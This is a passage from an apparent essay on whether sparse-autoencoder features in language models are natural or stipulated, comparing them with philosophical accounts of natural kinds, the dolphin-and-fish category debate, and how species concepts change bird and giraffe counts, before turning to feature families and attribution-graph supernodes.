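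The philosopher David Lewis thought that the world itself makes some properties more natural than others. He distinguished abundant properties, of which there is one for every set of things, from sparse properties, the few that make things genuinely alike. On his view, less natural properties take longer to define in terms of the most natural ones. "Grue" looks unnatural on this test because its definition needs green, blue and a date.

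Goodman had already noticed a difficulty with judging properties by the length of their definitions. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue": blue if someone examines it before 2030, and otherwise green. A person who started with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before 2030, and otherwise bleen", which is as long as our definition of "grue". The length of a definition therefore helps only if we know which properties to start from. Lewis looked to fundamental physics for them. In a network, the obvious candidates are the quantities that later layers respond to, which researchers can investigate experimentally. But naturalness in Lewis's sense comes in degrees, and "dog" and "greyhound" might both be quite natural.

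### What a feature would have to be like

Essentialists hold that a kind has some underlying property that makes things members of it. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures from 1970, that "one might very well discover essence empirically". He thought that if gold's yellow colour turned out to be an optical illusion, we would conclude that gold isn't yellow, not that there is no gold. A yellow metal whose atoms didn't have 79 protons would not be gold. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. Most people's intuition is that XYZ isn't water.

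On this account, a feature must have an internal structure that is present whenever the feature is and that explains its effects. The best candidate is a direction that later layers use. The texts that activate a latent would then be a surface sign, like gold's colour. Since the model still used the first letter of "short", an essentialist could say that the feature was present even though the main S latent did not activate. If two different structures activated the same "dog" latent, the latent would not pick out a single kind, just as "jade" names two different minerals.

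Richard Boyd's account is less strict. He held that a kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Animals of one species may share a camouflage colour, for instance, because predators eat the ones that stand out. No single property has to be essential, so an odd-coloured animal still belongs to the species.

A "dog" feature would be a natural kind if its typical properties (activity on texts about breeds, leashes and vets, and a tendency to make "barked" more likely) went together because of how the network works. They should then stay together when the researcher changes the corpus. If a "blue square" latent exists only because the researcher's texts contain many blue squares, its properties go together because of those texts and not because of how the network works.

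The philosopher Carl Craver objects that deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins involves convention. This is a particular worry for neural networks, because a typical layer connects every input to every output, and nothing like a cell's membrane marks off the part responsible for recognizing dogs. Matthew Slater's version of the account avoids the problem by requiring only that the cluster be stable enough to support predictions and explanations, whatever keeps it stable. That would be easier to test, though a researcher would still have to say how much stability is enough.

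Muhammad Ali Khalidi has proposed that kinds are nodes in causal networks, in which some properties of a kind's members regularly cause others. His book *Natural Categories and Human Kinds* begins with a list of the kinds that people recognise, which runs from protons to permanent residents and refugees.

On Khalidi's account, a feature must be caused by other parts of the network and have effects of its own. Information that a researcher can extract but the model never uses would fail this test. The order of two names in a sentence might pass, since Makelov and colleagues could control GPT-2 Small's predictions using just two directions built by hand to represent it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an edit can also work by pushing a network into a state it doesn't normally enter. Still, Khalidi's account seems to suit neural networks best, because researchers can intervene on them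 far more easily than biologists can on a species.

John Dupré allows many more kinds. His "promiscuous realism" holds that there are countless legitimate ways of classifying things, which often cut across one another. Gardeners call calla lilies and canna lilies "lilies", while botanists put both outside the lily genus. Dupré thinks each classification can be right for its purpose. He still counts himself a realist, because the things each one groups together have properties in common. He once argued that whales could properly be classed as fish. In *Are Whales Fish?*, he says he has come to doubt this, but not because he thinks the advance of science was irresistible.

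Features would easily qualify as kinds in Dupré's sense. Latents from several dictionaries could qualify, and so could "blue", "square" and "blue square" together. This standard may be too permissive. Anjan Chakravartty, another philosopher of science, argues that recent, more liberal versions of realism amount to conventionalism. A defender of Dupré's view has to reply that some classifications still fail. For example, "greyhound or teapot" fails because it supports no predictions beyond those we could make from knowing about greyhounds and teapots separately.

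Conventionalists deny that our classifications follow natural divisions, but they differ over why. Weak conventionalists, who may include John Locke, say that natural divisions could exist but science is unlikely to have found them. Strong conventionalists say that there are none. One of them, Steve Woolgar, wrote that "there is no object beyond discourse".

The problems with sparse autoencoders give some support to weak conventionalism about features, since a faulty tool may well miss the network's real divisions, but they hardly support strong conventionalism. Premise 2 is weaker than strong conventionalism, because it would also be true if the network had real divisions at several granularities.

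Ian Hacking further argues against strong conventionalism that people can invent a category and then find out whether anything belongs to it. His examples are child abuse, a category that paediatricians in Denver introduced in 1961, and satanic ritual abuse. Investigators found real cases of child abuse, but a British inquiry in the 1990s substantiated none of the charges of satanic ritual abuse. Similarly, researchers may look for a "deception feature" because they're worried about deception, but the model may not have one.

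### Elements, isotopes and the choice of granularity

Chemical elements are the strongest case for natural kinds, although the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds* reports that some philosophers deny that many elements qualify, especially if a kind needs an essence. Elements are still a good test of whether natural kinds have to come in a single granularity, because if elements don't require one, it's hard to see why features should.

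Every carbon atom has six protons. Most also have six neutrons, some have seven, and a very few have eight. These varieties are called isotopes. The isotope with eight neutrons, carbon-14, is radioactive, and half of any sample decays in about 5,700 years. A chemist studying how carbon burns can usually ignore the neutrons, while an archaeologist dating a bone has to distinguish the isotopes. Each chooses a granularity, but neither decides how many neutrons an atom has or how fast carbon-14 decays.

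Premise 3, as it stands, implies that carbon-14 is stipulated, because the archaeologist chose to classify atoms that finely. That can't be right. The premise runs together two separate questions: whether a boundary is real, and whether there is only one correct set of boundaries. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* likewise treats monism versus pluralism as a topic of its own. All four combinations of answers are possible:

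| | One correct set of boundaries | Several correct sets |
|---|---|---|
| **The boundaries are real** | A network with only one sparse dictionary, as in Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theorem | Carbon and its isotopes |
| **A decision fixes the boundaries** | The legal age of adulthood in one country | Weeds, for gardeners with different tastes |

Uniqueness therefore doesn't show that people discovered something. A country has only one legal age of adulthood, and its legislators made it up.

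None of the realist accounts above entails a unique granularity. Some essentialists, including Brian Ellis, even require kinds to form a hierarchy, in which any two kinds that overlap are either identical or one inside the other. A hierarchy with more than one level has more than one granularity, so "dog" and "greyhound" could both be kinds, but "blue" and "square" could not both be, because they overlap and neither contains the other. Chemical classes can overlap in the same way, though. Benzyl alcohol reacts both as an alcohol and as a derivative of benzene, and neither class contains the other. Khalidi and Emma Tobin have argued that the hierarchy requirement is too strict for science.

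A defender of premise 3 can reply that counting neutrons to distinguish isotopes doesn't change which atoms are carbon, whereas adding a "greyhound" latent to a sparse autoencoder can stop the "dog" latent from activating on greyhounds, an effect called absorption. If the boundary of "dog" depends on how many latents the researcher allowed, her choice seems to have helped draw it.

I think this is the best case for premise 3, but it applies to only some latents. The split between capital and lower-case L matches a difference in the text. But when a dictionary spreads a two-way distinction over ten latents with no obvious meaning, their boundaries may reflect only the effects of training. A better premise would be that a unit is stipulated if its boundary depends on the analyst's choice and matches no difference in the network. Researchers have to check this for each latent, because their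 choice of the dictionary's width doesn't settle it.

### The dispute among writers on AI

Bloggers interested in AI had much the same argument, mostly about whales and dolphins. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, took the conventionalist side in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines telling King Solomon that a whale isn't a *dag*, the Hebrew word for fish. Solomon replies that a *dag* is a finned creature that swims in the sea. He only wants to know which ministry should handle whale oil, and the ministry for *dag* has the ships, so genetics gives him no reason to change the word.

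Alexander compares categories to national borders. A border can be bad for the purposes of whoever draws it, but it can't be factually incorrect. It is a fact that whales have tiny hairs, but whether they are a kind of fish is negotiable. He says a category of "fish" that contained herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid, but only because it wouldn't serve any conceivable goal.

Zack Davis has argued against this position in several posts on the forum LessWrong. He agrees that a word has no single true boundary, since dolphins resemble fish in shape and mammals in ancestry. But he thinks a category can still be wrong, because people use categories to make predictions. Suppose that greyhounds weigh 30 kilograms and run at 70 kilometres an hour, corgis weigh 12 and run at 30, and the two are equally common. Someone whose only category was "dog" would guess that a 30-kilogram dog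 runs at the average speed, 50 kilometres an hour. To get the right answer, they would have to keep track of the difference between the breeds, whatever words they used.

*Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, one of Davis's later posts, considers the objection that a sailor doesn't need to predict the same things as a biologist. Dolphins and fish also form a real cluster, so why should someone who isn't a biologist prefer a grouping by ancestry? One answer is that ancestry affects a great many traits at once, including ones nobody has examined yet, so it is a better basis for predictions in general, though the sailor may still care more about fins.

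The disagreement reached the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. In *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, Davis complains that the leadership's public position on whether dolphins are fish changed from no in 2008 to yes in 2021. He thinks that if the reasoning about categories was good philosophy in 2008, it should still have been good in 2021.

Davis's argument seems stronger than Alexander's when applied to features. Alexander is right that a researcher's goals determine which distinctions are worth drawing. But a label on a latent implies predictions about when the latent will activate and what will happen if someone switches it off, and those predictions can be false.

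In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) classified five machine learning papers by their implicit philosophy. Three treated the structures in neural networks as human constructs ("structural idealism"), and none treated them as existing independently in nature ("structural realism"). This is weak evidence about the field because one person did all the coding and none of the five papers is about sparse autoencoders. The method also requires labeling structure as either discovered or imposed, so it has no obvious place for a researcher who chooses a granularity and then discovers what is there. Culcu suggests that future work should allow for hybrid positions.

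Williams and colleagues defend a position of that kind. They point out that feature splitting looks like a problem largely because researchers assume there is one correct decomposition to find. They would instead judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. Whether an intervention works depends on the network as well as on the researcher's aims, so this standard differs from Alexander's appeal to goals, although the two may sound alike. Someone who takes this view could accept the lists from two dictionaries of different widths and still reject a third because predictions based on it fail.

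## How species concepts change the number of species

Biologists have argued for decades about how finely to divide living things into species, and they have measured how much difference the choice makes. Species are harder to separate than chemical elements. Carbon-12 and carbon-14 differ by a whole number of neutrons, but populations of animals usually diverge gradually, so there may be no moment at which one species becomes two.

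### Three definitions

Ernst Mayr's biological species concept defines a species as a group of "actually or potentially interbreeding natural populations" that doesn't interbreed with other such groups. Joel Cracraft's phylogenetic species concept defines a species as the smallest group of organisms that share a line of descent and that an observer can reliably tell apart from others. Kevin de Queiroz's general lineage concept defines a species as a lineage of populations evolving separately from other lineages. He treats visible differences and the inability to interbreed as evidence of separation that can appear at different times.

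Suppose that rising seas cut off some finches on an island. After 50,000 years, every island finch has a white bar on its wing and no mainland finch does. After two million years, the two populations can no longer produce fertile young. The number of species then depends on the definition:

| Time since the separation | Biological | Phylogenetic | General lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 1 | 1 | 2 |
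| 1 million years | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 million years | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A biologist who knew everything about these finches would still have to pick a column.

Each definition also leaves something to judgment. Island and mainland finches never meet, so it's hard to say whether they could "potentially" interbreed. *Morphometric and genetic evidence for four species of gentoo penguin* gives this as one reason why Mayr's concept has led ornithologists to count too few species. Another is that birds can hybridise with quite distant relatives. Under Cracraft's concept, biologists have to decide whether to count only differences that are easy to see, such as a wing bar, or also a change in one letter of DNA. De Queiroz's concept doesn't specify how complete a separation has to be, or how long it has to last.

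### Twice as many birds

According to *Species delimitation in lemurs*, Agapow and colleagues estimated in 2004 that using a phylogenetic species concept increases the number of recognised species by 48 per cent, across organisms from fungi to mammals.

For birds, the increase may be larger. In *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?* (2016), Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues took a random sample of 200 from a list of 9,159 biological species. They searched museum specimens of each for populations with distinct plumage or shape. On average, each biological species contained 1.97 phylogenetic species, which implies about 18,000 bird species worldwide (with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 15,845 to 20,470). Most of the 200 contained only one phylogenetic species, but one contained 11.

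Three of the researchers each examined a third of the sample. Their averages were 1.66, 1.77 and 2.48, and the highest was from Cracraft, who had proposed the concept. The differences between the three distributions weren't statistically significant, and each researcher had different birds. But applying the lowest and highest averages to the whole list gives about 15,200 and 22,700 species, so even people who agree on a definition might disagree about thousands of species.

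Barrowclough and colleagues also had to decide what makes a population distinct. They counted qualitative differences in colour and pattern but ignored differences in size and shade that were only a matter of degree. They ended up with about half as many units as there are recognised subspecies. A stricter or looser rule would have given a different total.

Genetic studies of 437 biological species of birds found an average of 2.4 distinct groups in each. Counting every such group as a species would give about 22,000 bird species in all. Barrowclough and colleagues warn that this figure may be too high, because geneticists tend to study birds they already suspect of varying from place to place. In the Americas, the average rose from 1.4 groups per species at 50 degrees north to 3.5 near the equator. Changing the species concept therefore changes how much richer the tropics look than the north,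 as well as the total number of species.

The official count hasn't doubled. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which publishes the Red List of threatened species, had assessed 11,185 bird species as of its 2025 update, according to Down To Earth's *SOE 2026*. BirdLife International, which is responsible for the birds on that list, uses the biological species concept.

### How many species of giraffe?

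For about half a century, most taxonomists recognised one species of giraffe. Genetic studies then proposed four or six. Petzold and Hassanin (2020), in *A comparative approach for species delimitation based on multiple methods*, reanalysed the available DNA with several methods and found support for two to six species.

One of their methods was STRUCTURE, a program that sorts animals into genetic clusters. The user sets the number of clusters before each run, much as an interpretability researcher sets the number of latents in a dictionary. Petzold and Hassanin tried every number from one to ten, under 24 combinations of settings, and used two standard rules to choose the best number. Under the first rule, the best number was two for 14 of the combinations, three for 6 and four for 4. Under the second, it was three for 12 and four for 2, with no clear answer for the remaining 10.

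They concluded that three species had the best support. The southern giraffe has 12 genetic markers that all its members share and no other giraffes have. The Masai giraffe has seven, and the northern giraffe, including the reticulated giraffe of Kenya, has eight. The reticulated giraffe has none of its own in the nuclear genes they examined.

The IUCN's giraffe specialists had earlier treated giraffes as one species, saying it was "premature to alter the taxonomic status quo". In August 2025 they recognised four species, including the reticulated giraffe, according to IUCN's *An evaluation of the taxonomic status of giraffe (Giraffa spp.)*. Mongabay's *Giraffe is now officially four species* reports that they considered eight lineages and upheld four. They used genetics, measurements of hundreds of skulls, and evidence about the rivers and rift valleys that separate populations.

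The decision may change which giraffes get help. TRT World's *Africa's giraffes aren't all the same* gives the Giraffe Conservation Foundation's estimates of about 69,000 southern, 44,000 Masai, 21,000 reticulated and 7,000 northern giraffes. Counting them all as one species gives a total of about 141,000, which doesn't show how few northern giraffes there are. Those 7,000 were just as vulnerable when taxonomists divided them among several subspecies of a single species, but people tend to pay more attention to species. Official lists don't all change at once. CMS (2025), a November report for the Convention on Migratory Species, used the four species and noted that the Red List still had one, with a review planned for 2026.

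### A method that finds more species with more data

The most direct parallel to a larger dictionary comes from a statistical model called the multispecies coalescent. Two giraffes' copies of the same stretch of DNA descend from a single copy in a common ancestor. If the giraffes belong to populations that separated 10,000 generations ago and never interbred again, that ancestor must have lived at least 10,000 generations ago. Other stretches of DNA trace back to ancestors that lived at different times, but none after the separation. By comparing many stretches, a program can estimate whether a separation took place and when.

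A widely used program called BPP calculates how probable it is, given the DNA, that there is one species and how probable it is that there are two. But "species" in this model means only a population that stopped exchanging genes with others. *Embracing heterogeneity* points out that such a population need not be a species in the taxonomic sense, since the exchange might have stopped only briefly.

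Sukumaran and Knowles (2017), in *Multispecies coalescent delimits structure, not species*, argued that the method therefore can't tell a boundary between species from a boundary between populations of one species. In their simulations, populations split, and some later became new species at random. In one illustration, eight populations belong to three species. When they simulated DNA for such populations and analysed it with BPP, the program sometimes identified the populations rather than the species. In a talk the same year, they suggested that "Multipopulation Coalescent" would be a better name for the model.

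The developers of BPP replied with Adam Leaché in *The Spectre of Too Many Species* (Leaché, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). They confirmed that the program splits too finely but objected to the test. In the simulation, becoming a species had no effect on a population's DNA, so no method could have detected it from the DNA. They also thought it was unrealistic that a population could become a species in a single generation, since taxonomists normally recognize a species only after it has been diverging for a long time.

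This reply seems right about the simulation, but it also supports the broader point. If two hypotheses about which populations are species predict exactly the same DNA, we can't choose between them by sequencing more DNA.

Leaché and colleagues then showed why more data makes the splitting worse. They simulated two populations that exchanged ten migrants per generation in each direction, enough, in their view, to make them one species under any definition. Let $\tau$ be the time since the populations separated, measured in expected mutations per site. The one-species hypothesis is the special case $\tau = 0$. With a great deal of data, the best-fitting value under the two-species hypothesis, which leaves out migration, was about 0.00034. The true value was 0.01, so migration had made the separation look much more recent than it was, but the estimate was still above zero. Given enough DNA,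 the program will therefore assign a probability close to 1 to there being two species.

They suggest using the program to estimate how far apart two populations are, and then applying a separate standard to decide whether that is far enough. One such standard is the genealogical divergence index,

$$gdi = 1 - e^{-2\tau/\theta}$$

where $\theta$ measures the size of the population. It is 0 for populations that haven't separated and approaches 1 as they grow apart. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.2 means one species, a value above 0.7 means two, and anything in between is ambiguous. With $\tau = 0.00034$ and the simulated population size of $\theta = 0.01$, the index is about 0.07, so the two populations count as one species after all. The DNA determines the 0.07 (given the model), but biologists chose 0.2 and 0.7.

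The comparison with a sparse autoencoder goes like this:

1. Both methods score a description by how well it fits the data. BPP calculates the probability of the DNA, and a sparse autoencoder has its training loss.
2. A finer description often gets a better score. A second population accounts for small genetic differences, and separate latents for breeds can describe texts about dogs more sparsely.
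3. The score contains no term for the right level of detail. BPP doesn't measure whether a population deserves the rank of species, and the autoencoder's loss doesn't measure whether "dog" or "greyhound" is the proper unit.
4. Higher resolution therefore brings more units. Sukumaran, Holder and Knowles (2021), in *Incorporating the speciation process into species delimitation*, warn of a "proliferation" of false species as biologists sample more DNA and more places. Researchers who train wider dictionaries get more latents.

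BPP should stop splitting when it reaches populations that mix freely. If all giraffes bred freely with one another, the best-fitting $\tau$ would be zero, and more data would raise the probability BPP assigns to a single species. A sparse autoencoder has no such stopping point, because in the extreme case its loss rewards one latent for every data point. The populations that BPP finds may also be real even if they aren't species, whereas some latents match no difference in the network.

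The Molecular Ecologist's *False detection of "true" species under the multi-species coalescent model* (2017) reports that Sukumaran and Knowles recommended using other evidence, from anatomy, ecology or behaviour, to decide which of the populations are species. In the 2021 paper's method, biologists assign some of the populations to species, and those assignments are used to classify the rest. Interpretability researchers could do something similar by testing which latents have different effects on the model's behaviour. But the extra evidence helps to choose a level only if someone has decided which differences in behaviour matter.

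### Real branches and a conventional rank

Some biologists think one concept is correct. Mayr thought interbreeding mattered most because it holds a species together. If the finches met again and bred freely, the white wing bar might spread through the whole population or disappear, and the two phylogenetic species would merge. Barrowclough and colleagues prefer the phylogenetic concept because it records which populations have had separate histories, which is what people studying evolution want to know.

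Critics of the phylogenetic concept say that it gives no objective place to draw the line between species, and that it lets extinction create a species. If a bird is dark in the north and pale in the south, with every shade in between, nobody can divide it cleanly. If the middle populations die out, the dark and pale birds become easy to tell apart, although neither has changed. Gutiérrez and Garbino (2018), in *Species delimitation based on diagnosis and monophyly*, reply that other species concepts share these problems. Sparse autoencoders may have a version of the extinction problem, since two latents could look more distinct than they are if the sample of texts leaves out the intermediate cases.

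Pluralists think several species concepts can be correct. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that biologists ask different kinds of questions, some about history and some about how organisms work now, and need different groupings to answer them. John Dupré's promiscuous realism leads to a similar view of species. Marc Ereshefsky argued that interbreeding, natural selection and shared ancestry each produce real groups of organisms, and that these groups don't always coincide. Organisms that reproduce only asexually, for example, have ancestors and ecological niches but don't interbreed, so Mayr's concept doesn't apply to them.

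Pluralism causes practical problems. Garnett, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the use of taxonomy in the IUCN Red List*, found that 83 per cent of the IUCN expert groups dealing with species covered by CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife, don't use the treaty's species lists. Differences between lists can create legal loopholes. This is a reason to agree on one list, but people could do that without believing it is the only correct one.

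A third view, which Ereshefsky has also defended, distinguishes a group from its rank. The Masai giraffe is a group of animals with a shared history, whatever anyone calls it. "Species" is a rank that taxonomists give to only some groups. City status in Britain is similar, because the monarch decides which places get it and a place exists with or without it. St Davids has fewer than 2,000 people and is a city, while Reading has well over 150,000 and isn't.

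Garnett and colleagues' survey suggests that taxonomists do treat the rank partly as a matter of policy. Few of the groups they contacted work from a stated species concept, and 14 leave all the decisions to one person. Several mammal groups use the "traffic light system", the method behind the giraffe decision. It rates a proposed species green, amber or red according to the number and quality of the independent kinds of evidence for it. Groups have changed the criteria and their weights, so the same evidence could presumably earn different ratings from different groups.

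Ancestry limits the choice of rank. Sukumaran and Knowles's illustration has eight populations, A to H, on a family tree. Eight populations can be sorted into groups in 4,140 ways, but the tree allows only 22 if each group has to be a complete branch, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. One of the 22 puts all eight populations together, another keeps them all separate, and none puts A with F unless the group includes all the others. The three species in the illustration aren't among the 22, because one of them consists of A, B and C but leaves out D and E, which are closer relatives of C than A and B are. Biologists disagree about whether to allow such incomplete branches as species, so the figure of 22 depends on a rule that some of them reject.

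This is a problem for premise 3, which says that a unit whose granularity the analyst chooses is stipulated. Taxonomists choose where to divide the tree, but not which populations share a branch. The IUCN could have recognised three species of giraffe or eight, and either list would have named groups with real histories. The choice does partly determine the number of species, so there is no answer to how many species of giraffe exist until someone decides what counts as a species.

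A defender of premise 3 might reply that the branches aren't sharply divided. Two populations that exchange ten migrants a generation are barely separate, and somebody has to decide how little migration there must be to draw a boundary between them. That's true, but the amount of migration is still a fact about the animals.

### Why features may not form a tree

Features differ from species in some important ways, so the same account may not apply to all of them. It may work for dogs, with "greyhound" on a branch of "dog" and "dog" on a branch of "animal". The network would determine the tree, and the researcher would choose where to cut it.

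Apart from hybrids, an animal belongs to only one species, whereas a single word can activate many latents. "Blue" and "square" also overlap without either containing the other, which two branches of a tree can't do, so a latent for blue squares would need two parents. The list of six colours and shapes and the list of nine coloured shapes from the earlier example are therefore not coarser and finer divisions of a single tree.

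Living things don't form a perfect tree either. Petzold and Hassanin found that giraffes' mitochondrial DNA, which comes only from the mother, gives a different tree from the rest of their DNA. They attribute this mainly to past interbreeding between Masai and southern giraffes. Biologists can explain such exceptions because they know what produces the tree. Parents pass DNA to their offspring, and separated populations stop sharing it. No comparable process makes the concepts in a language model form a tree. A network might learn "corgi" before "dog", or learn both from the same texts.

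Features do acquire a history during training, though, and it might partly play the role that descent plays for species. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, studied two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at seven points in their training. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each point and looked for latents in different autoencoders that were active on the same text. Two latents could count as the same feature at different times if their activity had a correlation of at least 0.5. A "lineage" is a chain of such matches.

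This kind of lineage records persistence rather than descent, because one-to-one matching can't show a feature branching. If a "dog" latent divided into "greyhound" and "corgi" during training, at most one of them could continue the lineage, and the other would look like a new feature with no parent.

The researchers also built a hierarchy from overlapping activity. They drew an arrow from a broad latent to a narrower one in a later layer if enough of the narrower one's activity fell on text where the broad one was also active. A latent can have several parents, so the result is a network rather than a tree. The arrows also seldom mean "is a kind of". For example, one broad latent responds to words like "Although" and "Despite" at the start of a sentence, and its descendants include one for past-tense verbs such as "played", which occur in the same sentences as those connectives but aren't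 a kind of connective.

Stecher and colleagues tested the 916 arrows among the most persistent features and their descendants, and 99.6 per cent didn't qualify as taxonomic. That figure is probably too high, because the test required two latents to share at least half of the eight tokens that activated each most strongly, and a "dog" latent and a "greyhound" latent might easily fail it.

The history does give a reason to take some latents more seriously than others. Stecher and colleagues found 51 lineages in the smaller model that were stable at four or more of the six points after training began. Removing all 51 features raised the model's prediction error by 0.90 nats (a unit of information), compared with 0.57 for similarly broad but less persistent ones. The margins of error overlap, but in the larger model the gap was clear, at 0.52 against 0.14. Persistence therefore seems to be some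 indication of how much a model's predictions depend on a feature, though in the smaller model nearly all of the effect came from 19 features that were hard to interpret, such as ones that respond to garbled characters.

Even so, the number of persistent features depends on how strict the definition is. There are 43 if a feature has to be stable at five of the six points, and 37 if it has to be stable at all six.

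## Feature families and what they group

A researcher who can't decide whether "dog" or "greyhound" is the proper unit could keep both latents and record how they are related. A feature family is a group of related latents, usually one broad parent and several narrower children. Treating the family as the unit might weaken premise 1. Two dictionaries that differed only in how many children each family had would still contain the same main groups.

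### Families inside one dictionary

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced feature families in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used an OpenAI model to turn the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers into embeddings, each a single vector that represents a whole abstract. They then trained separate sparse autoencoders on the embeddings from each field. A latent in these autoencoders is therefore active on an abstract rather than on a word. For each field, they focused on autoencoders with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents, with 16, 32 and 64 active at a time.

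They distinguish families from feature splitting, which is a relation between dictionaries. For example, all three astrophysics dictionaries had a latent for periodic signals, but only the largest had one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (a type of very bright galactic centre). To study splitting, O'Neill and colleagues compared the directions of latents in different dictionaries. To find families, they looked at which latents in the same dictionary were active on the same abstracts:

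1. Keep only the latents whose labels are good at predicting when they will be active.
2. For each pair, count the abstracts on which both latents are active ($C_{ij}$), and divide by the number on which latent $i$ is active ($f_i$).
3. Discard any link where the result, $C_{ij}/f_i$, is below 0.1.
4. Keep the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop (a maximum spanning tree).
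5. Point each link from the more common latent to the rarer one. A latent with no arrow pointing to it is a parent, and everything reachable from it by following the arrows belongs to its family.
6. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in total, then drop families that are nearly the same as others.

Suppose a "galaxies" latent is active on 10,000 abstracts, a "dwarf galaxies" latent on 200, and both on 150. Dividing the overlap by the rarer latent's total gives 0.75, while dividing it by the more common latent's total gives 0.015. Using the rarer latent's total therefore makes it possible to group a rare latent with a common one, even though the common one is usually active without it.

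The threshold of 0.1 is low, since a latent active on 200 abstracts has to share only 20 of them with its parent. A latent active on a tenth of all abstracts would, by chance, be active on about a tenth of almost any other latent's abstracts. Few latents are that common (in the smallest dictionary, the average is 16 in 3,072, or about 0.5 per cent), but those that are will tend to look like parents, because the arrows always start from the more common latent. A latent can therefore count as a parent without representing a more general concept.

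A typical family had five to seven latents. To check whether each family had a common theme, O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o write a single description of each family and then predict from it which abstracts would activate the family. The typical F1 score was between 0.80 and 0.86 for astrophysics and between 0.73 and 0.80 for machine learning. Only 23 to 41 per cent of latents, depending on the dictionary, belonged to a family that met their standard for interpretability. They call the low-quality families mostly spurious.

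Some families were also much more hierarchical than others. In the two smaller astrophysics dictionaries, children were active with their parent 11 or 12 times as often as with one another, as one would expect of separate subtopics within a broader topic. In the largest machine learning dictionary, the ratio was only 1.2, although its families were easier to describe than those in the smaller ones. A group of latents can evidently have a clear theme without being a parent and its children.

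O'Neill and colleagues also used families to adjust searches for papers. Turning down a whole family worked better than asking a language model to rewrite the query, but turning one up did not. They suggest that someone who wants less of a topic wants less of all its subtopics, but someone who wants more may not need every subtopic. So a family isn't always a good substitute for a single broad latent.

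### How a threshold sets the number of families

Leask and colleagues use the similar term "latent families" for something different. Their families contain latents from two dictionaries, linked by the similarity of their directions rather than by shared activity. A family is any set of latents connected by a chain of these links. It has no parent and may contain several latents from each dictionary. These are the groups that Leask and colleagues swapped when stitching dictionaries together.

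Suppose a small dictionary has latents for "dog" and "cat", and a larger one has latents for "greyhound", "corgi" and "kitten", with these cosine similarities:

| | Greyhound | Corgi | Kitten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| **Cat** | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

The number of families then depends on how similar two latents have to be to get a link:

| Threshold | Families | Number |
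|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | dog, greyhound, corgi, kitten and cat | 1 |
| 0.70 | dog, greyhound and corgi; cat and kitten | 2 |
| 0.76 | dog and greyhound; cat and kitten; corgi | 3 |
| 0.79 | dog and greyhound; cat; kitten; corgi | 4 |
| 0.85 | each latent by itself | 5 |

At a similarity threshold of 0.40, "greyhound" and "cat" are in the same family even though their own similarity is only 0.20, because "dog" and "kitten" connect them. One moderately strong link is enough to merge two groups that otherwise have little in common.

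In this example, Leask and colleagues' threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 would give two families, and their threshold of 0.4 for Gemma would give one. They chose those values to pick out latents that carry new information, and there's no particular reason the same values should also mark the boundaries between families.

The choice doesn't have to be arbitrary, though. In the example, any threshold from 0.45 to just under 0.75 gives the same two families, while three or four families appear only in very narrow ranges. This gives some reason to prefer two, and the gap is a fact about the latents that doesn't depend on the researcher's preferences. Real dictionaries may not have such gaps. When Leask and colleagues matched each latent in a GPT-2 dictionary to its closest counterpart in a smaller one, many of the similarities clustered near the top of the scale, but the rest formed a long tail. As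 with the rank of species, someone may have to choose a cut-off, although the similarities themselves don't depend on that choice.

### Grouping by role in one answer

Researchers also group features when studying how a model answered a particular prompt. Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs show which features were active on a prompt and how they contributed to one another and to the answer. A graph can contain hundreds of features, so researchers combine those with similar roles into "supernodes". For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", they might combine several features related to Texas into one supernode, which forms a step between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin".

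Grouping features by hand takes one or two hours per graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group them based on their descriptions. In its instructions to the model, the right granularity depends on the prompt being analysed. On the Dallas prompt, neighbouring southern states might share a supernode, but Texas should have its own. If the prompt were about Atlanta, Georgia would need its own supernode and Texas could join the others. The supernode a Texas feature belongs to therefore depends on the prompt.

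The groups can still match something the model uses. Patel and colleagues tried their method on 100 questions about capitals, and in 97 of them it found a supernode for the unstated state or country. Suppressing that supernode made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely. The instructions influenced how finely the method grouped the features, but they couldn't have guaranteed that result.

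Patel and colleagues also compared their supernodes with ones made by people on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model had to pick out a member of a supernode from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 93 per cent of the time with the automated groups and 67 per cent with the human ones. This test probably favoured the automated method, which had used the same kind of descriptions to form its groups. When the test used passages of text instead, the scores were almost equal, at 83 and 82 per cent. On arithmetic prompts, the automated labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier researchers had found.

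*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by what they do. Two neurons count as similar if the same words in the prompt activate them and they raise or lower the probability of the same answers. An algorithm sorts the neurons into clusters, but the researcher has to choose how many. Arora and colleagues chose 64 for the questions about capitals and 20 for a set of prompts that could lead Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, to give harmful medical advice.

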